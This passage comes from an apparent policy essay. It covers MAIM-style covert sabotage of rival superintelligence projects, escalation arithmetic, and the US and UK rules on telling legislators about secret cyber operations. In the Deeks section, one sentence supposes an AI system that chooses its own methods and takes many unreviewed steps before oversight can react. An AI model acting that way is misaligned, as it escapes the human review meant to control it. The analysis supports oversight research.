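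Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the MAIM proposal against its critics. They argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor, and that a rival threatening to sabotage the project is defending itself. If they are right, the danger exists before anyone plans an attack. But their argument depends on the attacker having judged the project correctly, which outsiders can't check if the attack is secret.

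### Stakes too high for restraint

Schuessler sees a tension in Carson's theory, which requires large-scale war to be so damaging that every major power wants to avoid it, yet likely enough that they take trouble to prevent it. He thinks the theory tacitly assumes that the powers have only moderate interests at stake. They could tolerate losing in Spain, Korea or Afghanistan, so they could fight there with limited means. He doubts the same restraint would hold between the United States and China over Taiwan, where losing would be much more serious.

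Carson answers that wars can grow by accident as well as by intent. Leaders may retaliate step by step until they are fighting a war that neither side chose, so they value any tool that slows the escalation. The argument explains why governments keep secrets even when nobody wants a large war. It does not help much in answering Schuessler's harder question of what a government does if it thinks defeat would be worse than escalation.

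Many people who worry about superintelligence believe a state could face that choice. If a rival would soon gain permanent dominance through its AI project, no state could treat the outcome as a moderate interest. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But they add that governments might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop an opponent gaining a decisive advantage.

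Carson's theory fits early and minor sabotage better than a final attempt to stop a nearly finished superintelligence. Early on, both governments could still lose a little ground and recover. Near the end, the attacker would need a large and lasting effect, but Reiter points out that an intervention must stay fairly limited to stay hidden. China could not have pushed American forces back from its border in 1950 with a small covert force, so it intervened massively and accepted the risk that the United States would attack Chinese territory.

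High stakes may also weaken oversight. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which the research organisation RAND asked participants how the United States should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's traditional processes. These were not real decisions, but the result suggests that officials would be most tempted to bypass legislators when Carson's reason for secrecy was least reliable.

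### A threat that rivals know about and voters do not

Deterrence works by influencing what the other side expects, so MAIM's preference for attacks that leave few signs is hard to reconcile with its need for a known threat. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses a strict definition of deterrence, which requires a clearly communicated red line that the rival must not cross and a credible threat to harm the rival if it does.

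Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody seems willing to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can work even if victims don't know who attacked them, because the prospect of losing an expensive project to sabotage is discouraging whoever the saboteur might be. If talks fail to settle what each side will tolerate, they argue, early attacks can show a rival that it has gone too far.

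An anonymous attack may discourage investment in AI, but a government cannot learn from it which of its rivals objects, or to what. An attack can work as a message only if the victim recognises it as sabotage and can make a good guess about the sender. The attacks that are hardest to detect or trace are therefore the least useful for deterrence, although they might still slow a project down.

A government could try to solve this by warning the rival's leaders in private, through diplomats or intelligence officials, without telling its own public. The advantage is that leaders could more easily give in to a threat their voters had never heard of. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), expect that if American leaders acknowledged a Chinese threat and negotiated over it, opponents could accuse them of giving in to blackmail.

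A leader can also drop a private threat without embarrassment, which makes the threat less credible. Political scientists use the term audience costs for the political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment. A leader who threatens sabotage on television and then does nothing may suffer that damage at home, which gives the rival some reason to believe the threat. The attacker might make a private threat more credible by letting the rival discover a minor intrusion, but that would create some of the escalation risk the threat was meant to avoid.

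Private threats would also be hard to confine to political leaders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the key people on each side already believe that going too far could bring sabotage or military escalation. In the United States, those people include company executives, who make many of the decisions about AI development. If only the president received a warning, the companies might unknowingly cross the red line. If the government passed the warning on, more people would be in a position to reveal the threat.

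If threats were secret, voters in the threatened state might also see their AI industry slow down without learning why. Delaney suggests that an American government that yielded to Chinese pressure could say it was slowing down because of its own safety worries. That might prevent a crisis, but voters would be debating a safety policy without knowing that their government had made a concession to a foreign power.

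Most of what MAIM's defenders want would require more openness than secret attacks allow. Hendrycks and Khoja favour multilateral discussions of red lines, transparency about AI projects, and ways for states to verify that others are keeping an agreement. They also expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage against superintelligence projects, after which governments will have little difficulty justifying it at home and abroad, but governments can only justify attacks they admit to. Winter-Levy cites a related argument by the legal scholar Alexandra Perina that acts states keep secret cannot count as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law. A campaign of denied attacks would therefore do little to establish that such attacks are legitimate.

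### Whether AI sabotage would escalate or fail

Even a well-understood threat would be of little use if sabotage did not work. Wildeford and Delaney, both writing from IAPS, note that a victim can rebuild damaged data centres or move the training of a model elsewhere. AI progress is also gradual, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed large enough to justify an attack. Advanced AI might also imitate another country's coding style and methods of operation, so a hidden attack could provoke retaliation against a country that had nothing to do with it. Carson's theory does not allow for this because it assumes that major powers usually know who is intervening.

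The victim might also retaliate more severely than the attacker expected. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which in their reading left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept some risk of American AI dominance rather than risk nuclear retaliation. The United States could make them more hesitant to attack by promising massive retaliation for sabotage and by making its AI projects harder to observe and attack. Wildeford and Delaney consider this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear agreement on red lines.

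Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better security could leave a state that wants to enforce MAIM with only missiles. Well-funded AI projects will probably become harder to penetrate, and AI systems may find and fix many of the weaknesses that a saboteur would use. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, the state might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival's most advanced system was inside. Better algorithms and chips would also continue to reduce the need for large data centres, so any pause from sabotage would probably be temporary.

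Secrecy may fail to control escalation in the long term. A government might start with hidden attacks because they seem safe, commit itself to stopping a rival's project, and later find that only open attacks can do so. Citizens who had never heard of the hidden attacks would have had no chance to stop the policy before it became dangerous.

Other critics doubt that the threat is credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war.

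In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which AGI might lead a state to start a preventive war, a war fought to stop an unfavourable shift in power. They judge war unlikely in absolute terms, but relatively more likely if a state is trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to prevent someone else's. Their findings concern open war, so they don't show how often states would use covert sabotage. But if war is unlikely anyway, hiding an attack does less to prevent one, and the harm to accountability is harder to justify. The comparison also suggests that the country in the lead might be the attacker, whereas most discussion of MAIM imagines China attacking American projects.

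The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma raised by the RAND research. If leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to attack, it might be safer not to discuss the subject with them much. That would keep the whole reason for the conflict secret, as well as particular operations, and legislators and voters could not debate a danger that experts had decided not to mention.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these objections apply to any race for superintelligence. Poor intelligence about rivals' progress and sudden breakthroughs would frighten states even if no one had proposed MAIM, and an agreed ladder of responses would be safer than improvised attacks. They propose a red line at the point where AI systems conduct AI research without human involvement. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave rivals time to act.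 Even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its progress.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree. They think deterrence deserves further study because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is greater. Delaney estimates the odds of success, taking the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60% chance that China will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM operates as described. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that someone can take the strategy seriously and still think it will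 probably fail.

### Risk per attack and number of attacks

Carson's theory implies that a hidden attack is less likely to cause escalation than the same attack made openly. But a policy of secret attacks is not necessarily safer than a policy of open ones, because secrecy may lead a government to attack more often. Ministers can order a secret attack with much less trouble than an open one, which they must defend in public and take the blame for if it goes wrong. Hidden attacks may also need repeating, since an operation small enough to conceal will often do less damage.

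Hiding attacks can increase the total risk of escalation if it leads a government to make more of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each open attack carries a 4% risk of escalation and each hidden attack a 1% risk, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attacks leads to escalation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the risk per attack. The total risk is then 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, for two open attacks and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, for ten hidden ones.

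With these numbers, secrecy lowers the total risk only if it leads to no more than about four times as many attacks. Eight hidden attacks carry slightly less risk than two open ones, and nine carry more. If the government would not have attacked openly at all, even one hidden attack adds to the risk. Weeks's objection about self-made danger describes this situation. Such an attack might still be worth making if it stopped something worse, but its supporters could not claim that secrecy had reduced the risk of escalation.

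The comparison favours secrecy less if hidden attacks can be exposed. Suppose each has a 20% chance of becoming public. The effect depends on how dangerous an exposed attack is. Carson's work on open secrets suggests that a government can still show restraint by refusing to acknowledge the attack, so the risk might rise only to 2%. It might equal the 4% risk of an open attack, or be higher, say 8%, if the rival's public is angry about the deception as well as the damage.

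| Assumption about exposure | Average risk per hidden attack | Total risk from ten hidden attacks | Hidden attacks that equal one open attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack is ever exposed | 1.0% | 9.6% | 4.1 |
| 20% chance of exposure, 2% risk if exposed | 1.2% | 11.4% | 3.4 |
| 20% chance of exposure, 4% risk if exposed | 1.6% | 14.9% | 2.5 |
| 20% chance of exposure, 8% risk if exposed | 2.4% | 21.6% | 1.7 |

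In the last row, a government makes twice as many attacks because it can hide them, which cancels the benefit of hiding them. The chance of exposure may also be rising. Winter-Levy points to commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators such as the research group Bellingcat, which apparently unmasked the Russian agents sent to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain.

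The table treats each exposure as a separate event, which probably makes a long campaign look safer than it is. If each of ten attacks has a 20% chance of exposure, the chance that all ten stay hidden is only about 11%. After the first discovery, the victim would re-examine earlier failures and might uncover several attacks at once. Its leaders would then be responding to a campaign, under pressure from a public that had just learned of it.

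Real officials would not know any of these percentages, and the figures leave out how severe an escalation might be. But officials can count the attacks, and the number of attacks matters as much as the risk of each one. An overseer who reviews operations one at a time could approve ten in a row, each time correctly concluding that a hidden attack was safer than an open one, without ever considering the 9.6% combined risk of all ten.

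## Law and practice: what legislators are told about secret operations

If the American government sabotaged the training of an advanced AI model at a Chinese company and hid its role, members of Congress might hear about the operation before it started, two days after it ended or several months later. The timing would depend largely on which agency did the work and how government lawyers classified it. Under section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, an agency does not need the approval of Congress's two intelligence committees to begin an intelligence operation. The committees can still object, demand documents and try to cut off the money, but only if they know about it.

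### How the American rules arose

Until 1974 no statute required presidents to tell Congress about covert action, and CIA directors briefed a few senior members informally. That year, after newspapers reported the CIA's efforts to undermine Chile's government, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. It barred the CIA from paying for operations abroad, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to the relevant committees. Because presidents now had to approve each operation, they could no longer plausibly deny knowing about it.

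In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church documented CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders and unlawful surveillance of Americans. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977 (CNAS, 2019). The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 made these committees the main recipients of covert action reports. It also allowed the President, in extraordinary circumstances, to report a covert action only to eight congressional leaders, now known as the Gang of Eight.

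This system failed in the Iran-Contra affair. On 17 January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding, the formal presidential decision behind a covert action, that authorised secret missile transfers to Iran. He did not report it to the intelligence committees, which learned of the sales that November, after the press had exposed them. Meanwhile, the Senate committee was trying to improve its agreement with William Casey, the director of central intelligence. In 1986 Casey signed an addendum that promised notice before the first supply of significant military equipment in an ongoing operation. He reportedly signed it several months after Reagan had signed the Iran finding (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

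Congress rewrote the law in 1991. Presidents must now put findings in writing and cannot approve a covert action after it has happened, as Reagan had tried to do for a missile shipment in 1985. But Congress set no firm deadline for telling the committees about an operation if the President decides not to notify them beforehand. President George H. W. Bush had written to the Senate committee that he expected to report such operations within a few days, but he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer.

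### If the CIA does it

The current rules are in Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Secretly ruining a Chinese company's model would almost certainly meet their definition of covert action. The Congressional Research Service (2019) confirms that the rules cover hacking when an agency uses it in a covert action.

The President must first determine in a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write one, an official must record the decision when the President makes it and turn the record into a finding within 48 hours. This deadline is for writing the finding, not for telling Congress. The President must report the finding to both intelligence committees in writing, as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation begins.

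Under one of two exceptions, the President may report the finding only to the Gang of Eight in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", with written reasons for leaving out everyone else. Within 180 days, the President must either give all committee members access or send the eight leaders a new statement of reasons, and can renew the restriction with a new statement every 180 days without limit. The other committee members must be told that a restricted finding exists and be given a general description of it. In Pozen's terms, the operation is then a shallow secret on the committees and can remain a deep secret everywhere else.

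The President may also give no prior notice to anyone in Congress. The President must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but the statute sets no specific deadline. AI companies often release new models every few months, so even with a modest delay, the committees could learn of the sabotage only after it had taken effect and the target had moved on to another model.

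Eight informed leaders can do less than a full committee. Observers cited by the Congressional Research Service described earlier limited notifications as oral, often cursory, and open to only one or two senior staff. Since 2010 the President has had to report findings in writing, which gives leaders something to refer to later. But a leader who objects still cannot tell most colleagues why, and so would struggle to win a vote against the operation.

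The law also covers operations that expand after they are approved. A president might sign one finding to disrupt dangerous foreign AI projects and then approve several attacks under it. The President must notify the committees of each "significant undertaking", and judges significance by factors such as the risk of death, the cost, and the likely damage to diplomatic relations if the activity leaked. The number of earlier attacks is not a listed factor. Officials could therefore comply with the rule for each of ten attacks without ever telling a legislator the combined risk.

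Two other provisions are more demanding. The President must have a written plan for responding if each type of activity becomes public without authorisation, which addresses a question close to the one Treverton wanted presidents to ask. Section 3094 bars agencies from spending money on a covert action before there is a finding, or on any intelligence activity that Congress has refused to fund.

Congress can restrict secret operations through provisions that are themselves secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the public one main figure, the $81.9 billion that the administration requested for national intelligence, and puts the details in a classified schedule with "the legal status of public law". Legislators could use such a schedule to forbid or limit AI sabotage without having to show it to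 any foreign government. American voters would not see the schedule either, so they could not tell whether their representatives had banned the practice or funded it.

Spying is subject to looser rules because an operation whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence is not a covert action. It needs no finding, although section 3092 of the U.S. Code still requires agencies to keep the committees informed of intelligence activities in general. An agency could break into an AI company's network to learn how good its models are, and stay there, without a finding. If it later used the same access to damage a model, it would need a finding for the damage. Legislators would have to rely on the agency to recognise when its purpose had changed.

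### If the armed forces do it

The armed forces could carry out the same attack under different rules. A provision Congress added to Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code in 2018 treats a clandestine military operation in cyberspace as a "traditional military activity". The covert action law excludes such activities, so the attack would not need a presidential finding or a report to the intelligence committees.

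The word "clandestine" in section 394 is misleading because the section includes operations that the government never means to acknowledge. An attack can therefore be covert in practice without being subject to the legal rules for covert action.

The operation must meet one of several broad conditions. It qualifies if it is part of a military plan that the President or the Secretary of Defense has approved in anticipation of hostilities or has otherwise directed. It also qualifies if it helps deter or defend against attacks or malicious cyber activity aimed at the United States. A president who feared that a rival's model would be used for hacking could probably describe sabotaging the model as deterrence.

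Under section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees (the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers) in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" cyber operation. A peacetime attack normally counts as sensitive if officials rate any of these as medium or high: the chance of political retaliation, the chance of unintended detection, the expected collateral effects, or the expected intelligence gain or loss. The Secretary can also treat other operations as sensitive.

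The department makes these estimates itself. An official who plans a fault subtle enough that the victim will blame its own engineers can reasonably estimate a low chance of detection, and perhaps of retaliation too. The best-hidden attacks are therefore the easiest to keep outside the 48-hour rule. Section 395 also refers to effects against "a country", including its armed forces and proxy forces, but does not settle whether that includes a privately owned AI company.

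If officials decide that the operation is not sensitive, the defence committees should still hear of it at a quarterly briefing about the previous quarter, so an attack on 2 January might not come up until April. Section 396 requires separate notice, again within 48 hours, if the military uses a cyber tool as a weapon after approving it for that purpose.

How the law treats preparation for an attack is less clear. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 did not change the oversight of some preparatory operations, such as gaining access to a network in advance. Congress has since rewritten the definition of a sensitive operation, but it still covers only operations intended to achieve a cyber effect. Officials could argue that hidden access to a data centre has no effect until someone uses it. But a victim that discovers the access during a crisis may see it as the start of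 an attack.

If soldiers or agents damaged the building itself, the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* might also apply. They require written notice within 48 hours of a sensitive operation, and the sabotage would have to fit the definition of one.

The choice between the CIA and the military therefore determines which legislators hear about an attack, and whether they normally hear before or after it. Officials may have good reasons for choosing one over the other, such as better access or skills. But a government that wants to avoid questions beforehand can lawfully do so by choosing the military, without using either exception in the covert action law.

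### Programmes that few people may see

The tools for such an attack might belong to a special access programme, which restricts information more tightly than an ordinary top secret classification. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the Defense Department from starting one until 30 days after notifying the defence committees. In what is called a waived programme, the Secretary of Defense leaves particular information out of reports to the committees because including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give that information to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, at most twelve people counting the defence subcommittees.

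The waiver does not apply to the 30-day rule, so even a waived programme cannot lawfully begin without notice to the committees. However, the notice may contain little detail, because the section does not specify how much it must include. The initial notice matters more now because, according to a note in the Code, the duty to send annual reports on these programmes ended on 31 December 2021.

The intelligence agencies have their own version, called controlled access programmes. Under section 3091a of Title 50, an agency must notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and four congressional leaders before it sets up such a programme or a compartment inside it. Since December 2024, it also cannot spend money on a new one before giving notice. The Director of National Intelligence must brief the same committees and leaders on every programme at least twice a year. Section 3091a has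 no equivalent of the Gang of Eight exception, so committee members might learn that a compartment for AI sabotage existed even if they could not read the finding that authorised the sabotage.

For sensitive programmes elsewhere in the government that no other provision covers, section 3348a of the U.S. Code requires 30 days' notice to congressional leaders and a briefing before any spending. Under these rules, few programmes could lawfully exist without anyone in Congress knowing. But the rules mostly concern programmes, so a legislator who knows that a tool exists may not know when or against whom an agency has used it.

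### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, partly in response to the secret bombing of Cambodia. The resolution requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending the armed forces into hostilities, and to report in writing within 48 hours of doing so. The President must end the involvement within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The 60 days start when the report is submitted or due, whichever comes first, so they can begin up to two days after the fighting does. The President can add 30 days if troops need more time to withdraw safely.

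Secret AI sabotage would probably not trigger the War Powers Resolution. CIA officers are not armed forces, and a military hacker working from Maryland has not entered foreign territory. The resolution also does not define hostilities. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that months of air strikes on Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because American personnel faced little danger, and the people carrying out a cyberattack would face even less. Section 394 of Title 10 also affirms that the military may conduct cyber operations "short of hostilities".

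A law from December 2023 may apply more widely. Section 1543a requires the President to report to the defence and foreign affairs committees within 48 hours of any incident in which the armed forces "are involved in an attack or hostilities", unless another report or a specific authorisation covers it. The section does not define "attack", which could include a cyberattack that destroys a data centre's equipment. Officials who disagreed with that reading would not send a report.

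| Legal route | Who in Congress should hear | When | How officials can limit or delay notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Before it begins | Tell only the Gang of Eight, or wait and report "in a timely fashion" |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards | Judge that it is not sensitive |
| Other military cyber operation | Defence committees | Next quarterly briefing | Say little at the briefing |
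| Defence special access programme | Defence committees | 30 days before the programme starts | Give a brief notice, and waive details in reports |
| Controlled access programme | Intelligence and appropriations committees, and four leaders | Before anyone sets it up | Describe the programme vaguely |
| Armed forces sent into hostilities | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate | Within 48 hours | Deny that hostilities exist |

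### How notice worked in 2025 and 2026

Oversight depends on ordinary intelligence reports as well as formal notices, and Congress has not reliably received those reports during the second Trump administration. Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported for Reuters that legislators and their staff stopped receiving reports from the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, for brief periods after the American military intervention in Iran in June 2025 and after the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Gabbard's team had accused legislators of leaking to the press. Her office also stopped briefing Congress on election threats in 2025, but her successor, Jay Clayton, has resumed those briefings.

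Banco and Landay rely on anonymous sources, and the pauses they describe were in intelligence reporting. Their account does not show that anyone withheld a covert action finding. But both pauses came just after a use of force, when legislators most needed to know how the other side might respond. After a secret attack on an AI project, a similar pause could leave the committees with formal notice of the attack but no information about its consequences.

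The usual reason for telling fewer legislators about secret operations is the risk of leaks, but executive branch staff also leak or misuse secrets. In 2026, prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified knowledge of the timing of the Maduro raid to win more than $400,000 on a betting site, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). An AI sabotage programme would create similar temptations, because an investor could make a lot of money from knowing in advance that a company's next model will fail.

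The same House bill criticizes the "opaqueness" of some intelligence budget documents and says that agencies have left significant funding out of the material that justifies their requests. This weakens Congress's strongest power, because a committee cannot refuse to fund a programme it cannot find in the budget.

The administration has been secretive about AI policy in particular. In August 2026 it announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models before release. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

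The government produced none of the key documents on its framework for reviewing AI before release, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director told the nonprofit that officials had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and that every page was exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post about the letter and its accompanying index, reports that the framework is seven pages long. The office claimed exemptions for it covering classified information, material protected by other statutes, and internal or privileged discussions. Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the legal authority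 behind the framework.

A government that treats every page of a voluntary framework for testing AI models as exempt from disclosure would probably disclose even less about a policy of attacking foreign AI projects. Testing models is very different from sabotage, though, and there may be good reasons to hide parts of the framework, such as which weaknesses the testers look for. The secret is also shallow, because the public knows that the document exists and can go to court over it.

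Curlee (2026), in *After Good Faith*, reports that the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. The incentives of the committees that can demand documents on any covert action, including its legal basis, will therefore change in January 2027, when the opposition begins to chair them. Curlee urges the new Congress to demand answers about the administration's treatment of the intelligence agencies, but has a personal stake in the dispute as a former CIA analyst whom the administration dismissed from the National Security Council staff. Committees tend to ask more questions under divided government, though presidents may share less with those they regard as hostile.

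### AI companies as targets and participants

The reporting rules cover the actions of American agencies, and they do not require anyone to tell Congress when a foreign state sabotages an American AI company. Suppose the armed forces secretly damage a Chinese model and China secretly retaliates against an American one. The defence committees may know about the first attack, the company may know about the second, and the intelligence committees may have heard a little about each. Legislators writing AI laws on other committees may know about neither, and if the Chinese attack becomes public, they may think it was unprovoked.

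Companies may also help to carry out attacks. The House intelligence bill for 2027 would increase funding for access to the most advanced AI models, for use in intelligence collection and cyber operations, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. An agency might use an American company's model to find weaknesses in a Chinese rival's systems, or ask the company's engineers what kinds of damage would be hardest to notice.

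A covert action finding must state whether the government expects to use a third party in a significant way. This provision was a response to Iran-Contra, in which private dealers and foreign governments carried out much of the operation. But it does not cover government contractors, and many AI companies are contractors. The finding also does not have to name the third party. A committee could therefore approve of an operation without learning that the company involved stood to gain commercially from its competitor's failure.

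In some cases, company employees could tell legislators what the government has not. Under Section 3347 of the U.S. Code, secrecy agreements for outsiders who work on intelligence activities must include a statement that the agreement does not bar disclosures to Congress. An engineer who believed that an operation was illegal or reckless could therefore report it to legislators without breaking the agreement. Whether the engineer would do so depends largely on whether they know about this right and whether the company would punish them for using it. An engineer who supplied a tool without knowing it was for a secret operation would have nothing to report.

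### The double black box

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks thinks AI will make secret agencies harder to oversee, even when legislators receive every notice they are due. Her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) describes classification as one black box, because it hides national security decisions from the public. AI is a second box inside the first, because even developers often cannot explain why a system produced a particular result.

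Officials' reliance on AI is a problem for what Deeks calls secrecy surrogates, who are cleared to see secret government activity and check it on the public's behalf. They include legislators on the intelligence committees, judges and inspectors general. Surrogates can get past government secrecy by demanding documents or questioning officials. But if an official relied on an AI system's recommendation, the documents may record only what the system recommended and that the official accepted it.

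If an agency sabotaged a foreign project because an AI system estimated that the project was close to superintelligence, a legislator who asked why might receive a probability and a list of sources. To judge the estimate, an intelligence committee would need to know how often the system had been right before, how it handled deceptive evidence, and whether slightly different data would have changed the answer. These committees have small staffs, and most outside AI experts lack the clearances needed to advise them. An AI system that chose its own methods could also act so fast that it took many steps nobody had reviewed before a 48-hour notice was due.

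Deeks leaves room for agencies to use AI. One of her proposals is a law, modelled on the covert action rules, that would require the President or other senior officials to approve high-risk military and intelligence uses of AI, and would require notice to Congress. That would make someone answerable for each use, but the law would also have the weaknesses of the existing rules, including vague deadlines.

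AI could also help overseers, which is consistent with her argument. An agency can make an AI system keep a full record of its steps, which a case officer's memory cannot provide. Technical staff with security clearances could run the same system on altered evidence to see whether it still recommended an attack. But the agency would have to give the committee the system as well as a report about it, and current law does not clearly require that.

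### The British committee

The United Kingdom gives its legislators later access to operations but publishes more of their findings. The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, whom the prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints. It oversees the domestic, foreign and signals intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ). Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it can normally examine an operation only if the operation has ended and is of significant national interest. The government can make exceptions by asking for an inquiry or volunteering information.

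If British intelligence sabotaged a foreign AI project, a secretary of state would authorise it, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee would have no right to be told beforehand. A long campaign might remain "ongoing" for years, which would prevent the committee from examining it. American committees are better placed to learn of such operations, at least when the CIA carries them out.

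The British committee regularly publishes reports on its inquiries and marks deletions with asterisks. The prime minister controls what it deletes and can delay publication. Boris Johnson received the committee's report on Russian interference in October 2019, but it was not published until July 2020, after a general election. In 2018 the committee said it had cut short an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question the officers it needed. British and American legislators therefore share a basic weakness, because both depend on the executive for the facts they are supposed to check.

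### Whether oversight weakens security policy

The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues in *Democracy Declassified* (2014) that oversight can help security, though officials often treat it as a hindrance. If citizens cannot tell justified secrets from abusive ones, as Sagar fears, they will be less willing to pay for policies they cannot see. They have more reason to give the government the benefit of the doubt if they expect someone with access to the secrets to investigate later and expose any abuse.

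Colaresi compared democracies by how well outsiders could check security policy after the fact. His measure covered freedom of information laws that apply to national security, the legislature's investigative powers, and press freedom. He found that democracies with stronger oversight had greater public support for defence spending and more success in international disputes. These findings weaken the claim that a democracy must choose between informing its legislature and competing with a rival.

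Countries with strong oversight also differ from others in ways such as how much citizens trust government, so the effect of oversight is hard to isolate. The comparisons cover defence policy as a whole, most of which is public, so they are weaker evidence about secret sabotage. Public support also does not show that overseers judged well, because a committee that approved everything might reassure voters who would have objected had they known the facts.

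Colaresi's argument also depends on citizens eventually learning whether officials abused their trust. American law has fairly strong requirements for informing selected legislators but weak ones for informing anyone else later. If voters never hear what the committees found, they have little reason to believe that a secret AI policy has passed a serious check.

### Informing legislators without informing the rival's public

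The risk of escalation is mainly a reason to keep an attack out of the news, so it is compatible with closed briefings. A rule that all members of both intelligence committees must be told about any attack on a foreign AI project would raise the number of informed legislators from eight to about forty. This would bring some risk of leaks, but a mixed group of forty is more likely to include someone who understands AI, someone who doubts the estimate of retaliation and someone prepared to oppose the operation. Members of the defence committees should also be told when the military is involved, because at present each set of committees may see only part of a campaign.

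Congress could also replace "in a timely fashion" with a fixed period, such as 48 hours, and require notice before a military cyberattack on an AI project in peacetime. Presidents would probably object that the Constitution lets them wait in emergencies. That objection is fairly weak for AI sabotage, because gaining access to a well-defended project and planning a subtle fault would likely take weeks or months, which leaves time for a briefing. A narrow exception could cover the rare opportunity that appears suddenly.

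Notifying legislators of each operation separately would still not tell them the risk of the whole campaign. Congress could require the President to report, with each new attack, the number of earlier attacks on the same country's AI projects and officials' estimate of the combined risk of escalation. The estimate would be rough, but legislators could compare it with earlier ones and ask what had changed, and officials would have to consider the attacks together.

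Ending waivers for AI programmes would strengthen oversight less than it might seem. Waivers never removed the duty to notify the defence committees before a programme starts, and the annual reports whose contents they once restricted are no longer mandatory. Congress would also need to make those reports mandatory again and specify what a first notice must contain. It could require the notice to state at least the type of target, the most serious effect the programme could have, and whether a private company is taking part.

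Of these measures, only delayed disclosure informs voters. Most classified American records become due for automatic release after 25 years, with wide exceptions for intelligence. That is too slow for AI, because by then the officials responsible would have retired and the technology would be unrecognisable. A law could instead require the government to publish the number of operations and their general purpose after four or five years, and keep methods and individual targets secret for longer. Voters could then at least judge the party responsible, even when the president had left office.

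Releasing the figures earlier would be riskier. The rival's citizens would also read them, and some might demand a response to attacks their leaders had chosen to overlook. Its engineers might re-examine old failures. Carson is mainly concerned with pressure during a crisis, so these risks should shrink with time, but a rivalry over AI might not have eased after five years. A government could reduce the risks by publishing a combined total for several countries, but this would also tell voters less.

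A 1976 Senate resolution allows the intelligence committee to vote to disclose classified information and, if the President objects, allows the full Senate to decide. The Senate has apparently never used this procedure to release a secret over a president's objection. Even so, if officials had told the committee about a planned attack on a foreign AI project, they would have to consider that the committee might vote to disclose it.

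## Case histories: what concealment achieved and what it cost

Some of the best evidence on whether hiding an attack keeps a war small comes from past conflicts that governments hid, including some that led Congress to write its reporting rules. The Soviet-American air battles over Korea fit Carson's theory well. The American bombing of Laos and Cambodia fits it less well, because much of the secrecy was meant to keep the bombing from voters and legislators who might have stopped it. The conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States was mostly covert for years and then became an open war.

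### The air war over Korea

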